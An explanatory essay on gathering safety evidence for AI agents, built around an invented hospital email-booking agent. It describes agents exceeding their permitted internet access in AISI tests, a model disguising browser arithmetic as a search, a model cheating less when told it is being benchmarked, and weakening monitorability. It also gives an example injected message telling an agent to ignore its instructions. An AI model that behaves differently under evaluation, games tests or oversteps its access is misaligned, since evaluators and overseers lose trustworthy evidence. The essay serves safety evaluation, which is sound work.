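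The hospital can gain some evidence without risk by running the new version in the background for a few weeks. The old version drives while the new one receives the same sensor data, and staff review the moments when the two disagree. This works well for finding people whom only one version detects, but it can't show how people would react to the new version's driving. The hospital would learn that by installing the new version on one robot, with an attendant, before updating the other nine. It should also avoid changing the limits at the same time as the software, or it won't know which change caused any difference.

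## Language models and software agents with open-ended inputs

The hospital could describe its robot's surroundings with ten or eleven variables, such as speed and light level. It can't do the same for a language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text, because users can type anything into it. Developers also connect these models to tools that read files, send messages and change records. Engineers call a model an agent when it chooses such actions step by step.

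Suppose the invented hospital gives its outpatient office an agent that answers patients' emails. It can look up appointments, move them, order taxis for patients who can't drive, and write replies. It handles about 200 emails a day. (These figures are invented too.)

### Text without bins

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ twenty-word messages, most of them nonsense. The main difficulty, though, is that text has no scale like the one for light levels, where a tester can treat 200 lux as close to 210. "Cancel my appointment if the scan is clear" and "Cancel my appointment, as the scan is clear" are nearly identical in wording, but only the second is a request for the hospital to cancel now. A patient could make the same request in Polish without using any of those words.

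Testers can still sort messages by language, length or topic, but one correct reply about parking is little evidence that the next will be correct. They can also use a neural network to place messages in an abstract space, as researchers did with traffic scenes. But two messages close together in that space may need opposite replies, so nobody can state how far from a tested message a passing result still holds.

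The agent also changes the state it works in. *AutoSpec* (2026), a paper on safety rules for agents, describes that state as the conversation so far, the tool outputs and the condition of the environment. Each action brings a new observation, which becomes part of the next state. An agent that chooses among six actions at each of twelve steps has about 2.2 billion possible sequences of actions.

Suppose the agent misreads a date at the second step and moves the wrong appointment, and another patient takes the empty slot. The agent is then working with a booking system that contains its own mistake, a state that no recording of the old office would include. The next version of the agent will make different mistakes and reach different states, so recordings made with one version are an imperfect guide to another.

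### Operating domains for general-purpose models

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposes extending the operating domain from driving to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can evaluate the safety of a general-purpose model as such, because it has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

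The proposed domain has five categories, which the hospital might fill in like this:

| Category | Entry for the email agent |
|---|---|
| Application | Outpatient bookings, excluding medical advice |
| Users and agents | Patients, relatives who write for them, booking clerks |
| Vector (where harm can enter or spread) | Emails, the booking system, outgoing replies |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language |
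| Assets | Patient records, clinic time, the taxi budget |

These entries are useful prompts for a hazard analysis. For example, the fourth row might lead someone to ask whether the agent offers worse slots to patients who write poor English. But they don't form a boundary the way 200 lux does, because a light sensor can detect a dark corridor, while someone or something has to interpret an email to decide whether it asks for medical advice. An email can also combine a scheduling request with a medical question, as when a patient asks to postpone a scan because the pain has gone.

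Khlaaf also distinguishes being safe from doing what the developers intended. An agent that fills every clinic slot, as instructed, would pass a test of how well it follows instructions, but it may still harm a patient whose urgent appointment it moves to make room.

Ordinary software can also have an operational design domain. In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) define this domain for any computing system as the combinations of context and performance that satisfy the system's requirements and constraints. They note that a complete definition is often difficult or impossible.

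More recent proposals deal with agents specifically. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the domain as a certified set of states of the world, described by physical layout, sensors, context (such as time of day), authorisation and social norms. In their example, a language model directs a care robot to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that visit and lets the rest of the plan continue.

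They add an "autonomy envelope", which sets how freely the agent may act in its current conditions. It consists of a level of autonomy, the permitted tools, and the number of steps the agent may take before a checkpoint. In the outpatient office, the agent might normally take ten steps with all its tools. When the booking system is running from a backup, it might only propose changes and stop after three steps.

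Bensalem and colleagues want three separate checks: that a plan fits the user's wishes and the rules, that the world is inside the domain, and that each action is safe as the system carries it out. If these hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

probability that all three hold ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If three checks each succeed with 99% probability, all three succeed with at least 97% probability, however their failures are related. At 200 emails a day, that still allows six failures a day. At 60% each, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. Finding the probabilities is harder, because an agent's steps depend on one another and conditions change after release. Bensalem and colleagues list both as open problems for the architecture, which they have only sketched.

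Many developers write the operating domain into the model's instructions, as a policy on which requests to accept. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests this approach by setting up 21 agents with different purposes and sending each a mixture of requests, including forbidden ones that resemble permitted ones. It scores both refusals and acceptances, since an agent that refused every request would never leave its domain but would be useless. Such a policy depends on how the model interprets each message, which is also what the tests are meant to check.

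### Limiting what the agent can do

The hospital can limit what the agent can do in response to patients, even though it can't limit what they write. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes domain-specific agents from general-purpose ones, some of which can control a computer's whole screen and keyboard. A domain-specific agent, such as an airline's booking agent, may have tools only for finding tickets and giving refunds.

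The outpatient agent could have these limits:

| Action | Limit | Worst direct result in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Look up appointments | Only those of the patient whose address sent the email | Someone using that patient's account sees them |
| Move appointments | 50 a day, with each old slot held for 24 hours | Clerks have 50 moves to reverse |
| Order taxis | £40 each, £400 a day | The hospital wastes £400 |
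| Reply | Only to the address in the patient's record | Depends on what the reply says |
| Delete records, change prescriptions, browse the web | No tool | None |

The taxi limit holds for all 10⁹⁴ messages, including one that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and order a thousand taxis. As in the proofs about braking, a limit removes the need to list every situation. It also lets testers sort payments into bins, which they couldn't do with the text. They can't try every email, but they can check that the payment software accepts £40 and refuses £40.01.

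This works only if ordinary software outside the model enforces the limit. If the hospital only writes "never spend more than £400" in the agent's instructions, the model has to interpret that sentence, and other text may override it. The hospital also has to trace the indirect ways the agent can act. For example, if another program sends letters from a folder where the agent can save files, the agent can send letters.

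Even evaluators have had trouble keeping agents within a safe operating range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking abilities, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real systems (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. Tighter access makes such tests safer but may also make them less like real attacks.

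The hospital can require a person to approve irreversible actions. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) makes approval a separate part of an agent's specification, alongside the knowledge the agent uses and the systems it acts on. But approving 200 replies a day at a minute each would take a clerk three hours and twenty minutes, and a clerk who has approved the last 500 without a problem may start approving replies without reading them.

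### Harm within the limits

Suppose a patient writes to a scheduling agent, "I've had chest pains since Sunday. Can I move Thursday's heart appointment to next month?" The agent moves it and replies that next month is fine. It has looked up the right patient, moved one appointment, spent nothing and written to the correct address. The patient may die because of the delay, even though each of these actions is within the agent's limits.

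The move is reversible in theory, but a clerk can restore the slot within 24 hours only if someone notices, and nobody can undo the reassurance the patient has already read. The daily limits also don't account for errors that accumulate over many days. If each wrong move looks normal by itself, fifty a day add up to 1,000 in twenty working days.

Actions that are harmless separately can also cause harm when combined. The agent may be allowed to look up a patient's appointment at a fertility clinic and to write to the address on record, but a letter about the appointment could reveal it to a relative who shares that address. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that enforcement may block individual unsafe actions without establishing whether the whole task is safe.

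The hospital could tighten the limit on replies by making the agent choose from a dozen fixed templates, with blanks for dates and places. Staff could then check every template, and no reply could contain improvised medical advice, but patients with unusual questions would get less help. The agent would still have to pick "a nurse will ring you today" instead of "your appointment has moved" for the patient with chest pains, so the hospital needs evidence about how the agent reads such emails.

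### Replaying real conversations

The simplest way to get a representative set of emails is to sample the inbox at random, which doesn't require dividing the text into bins.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes an attempt at OpenAI to predict a new model's misbehaviour before release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way to check their predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

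Replaying conversations correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 comparable cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, barely better than chance. Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations did not beat assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least that factor.

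The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The hospital should therefore check that its test copy of the booking system behaves like the real one before checking whether last month's emails are out of date.

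Replaying recorded sessions is harder with agents, because a replayed agent must be able to move appointments, for example, without moving any real ones. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the simulator received the original session, a matching copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only network access.

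Outside evaluators rarely have private conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made predictions using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were within a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as for the others. Old chats contain few long tasks with tools, so evaluators should not approve an agent based on those chats alone.

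Replay also misses rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same email can produce a safe reply 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. Tests usually record only whether each reply was good or bad, not how likely a bad reply was. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given message produces a bad reply the message's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by generating many replies. They can also calculate the chance of one particular reply from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in it.

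These probabilities contain information even when no test fails, much as near misses do on the road. If p(n) is the highest elicitation probability to expect among n messages, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln p(n) ≈ A × n⁻ᵏ

where A and k are constants. They fit these to the ten riskiest messages in the test, then extend the curve to the number of messages expected in use. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that also deals with the height of the worst flood in a century.

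Suppose the hospital calculates the chance, p, that its agent replies "it's fine to wait" to each of 1,000 emails. The highest chance is 0.1%, and the cutoff for the riskiest 1% of emails is 0.01%. With only these two points for illustration, −ln p is 9.21 for 100 emails and 6.91 for 1,000, so it falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of emails.

| Emails | −ln p | Chance of the dangerous reply to the riskiest email |
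|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

An ordinary test with one reply to each of the 1,000 emails would almost certainly have found no dangerous replies. Over 100,000 emails, or about two years' work, the forecast probabilities for the riskiest 1% add up to an expected total of roughly 0.5 dangerous replies, or about a 40% chance of at least one.

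Jones and colleagues tested the method on several older Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. But the average error of the main method, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and confusing one in a billion with one in ten million matters less than the ratio suggests.

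The hospital should treat the 2.1% as a warning to change the agent, but it shouldn't treat a low forecast as permission to release it. The ten riskiest messages in a different sample could give a noticeably different curve. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while large services handle billions of messages. Above all, they assume that the test messages come from the same source as the messages in use, which the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass also requires.

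When people look for weaknesses, the forecast for the riskiest message still matters, but the average over ordinary patients doesn't. Someone who finds the email with a 2.1% chance of a dangerous reply can send it a hundred times, which gives them an 87% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply.

### When a model recognises a test

Even a perfect sample of messages can give the wrong answer about safety if the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. The state then includes whether the situation looks like a test, because that affects whether the system behaves safely.

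Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript in a set came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

This resembles the hospital that tested its robot on wet floors only at night, in that nearly all the tests fall in a different bin from nearly all the real use. The hospital could fix this by testing on wet floors during the day. Here the condition that matters is how the model interprets the situation, which a tester can't control in the same way because removing one clue may leave others.

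Suppose the email agent gives unsafe replies to 1% of the emails it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, the unsafe reply rate measured in testing is about 0.11%. If it mistakes 5% of real emails for tests, the rate in use is about 0.96%, nearly nine times higher. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not close this gap.

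Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests exaggerated the danger. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. A wrong description of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. A model's guess about what the tester wants may therefore matter more than whether it recognises a test.

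*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a small experiment on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, testers can't assume that a finding about one version applies to the next.

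AISI's own pre-release tests suggest that the problem is growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. In one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The model may have considered this without concluding that it was being evaluated, and neither would prove that it acted differently. But because the question arose in nearly every run, testers have few runs without it for comparison.

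The same trend affects runtime monitors, many of which read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, so an operator can't count on them to catch what the tests missed.

Replaying real conversations helps keep a model from recognizing a test. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real use. Replaying helps least with rare dangers. If no patient has yet mentioned chest pains while asking to postpone a heart appointment, the hospital has to invent the email, and it may look invented.

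The payment and booking software applies the limits on taxis and appointments in the same way during tests and in use, so those limits don't depend on any of this. The replies do, so the hospital should keep checking them after release. A clerk could read 50 randomly chosen replies a day before they go out, without the agent being told which ones. After 60 working days without an unsafe reply, the rule of three would put the rate at no more than 0.1%, which could still mean one unsafe reply a week at 200 emails a day.
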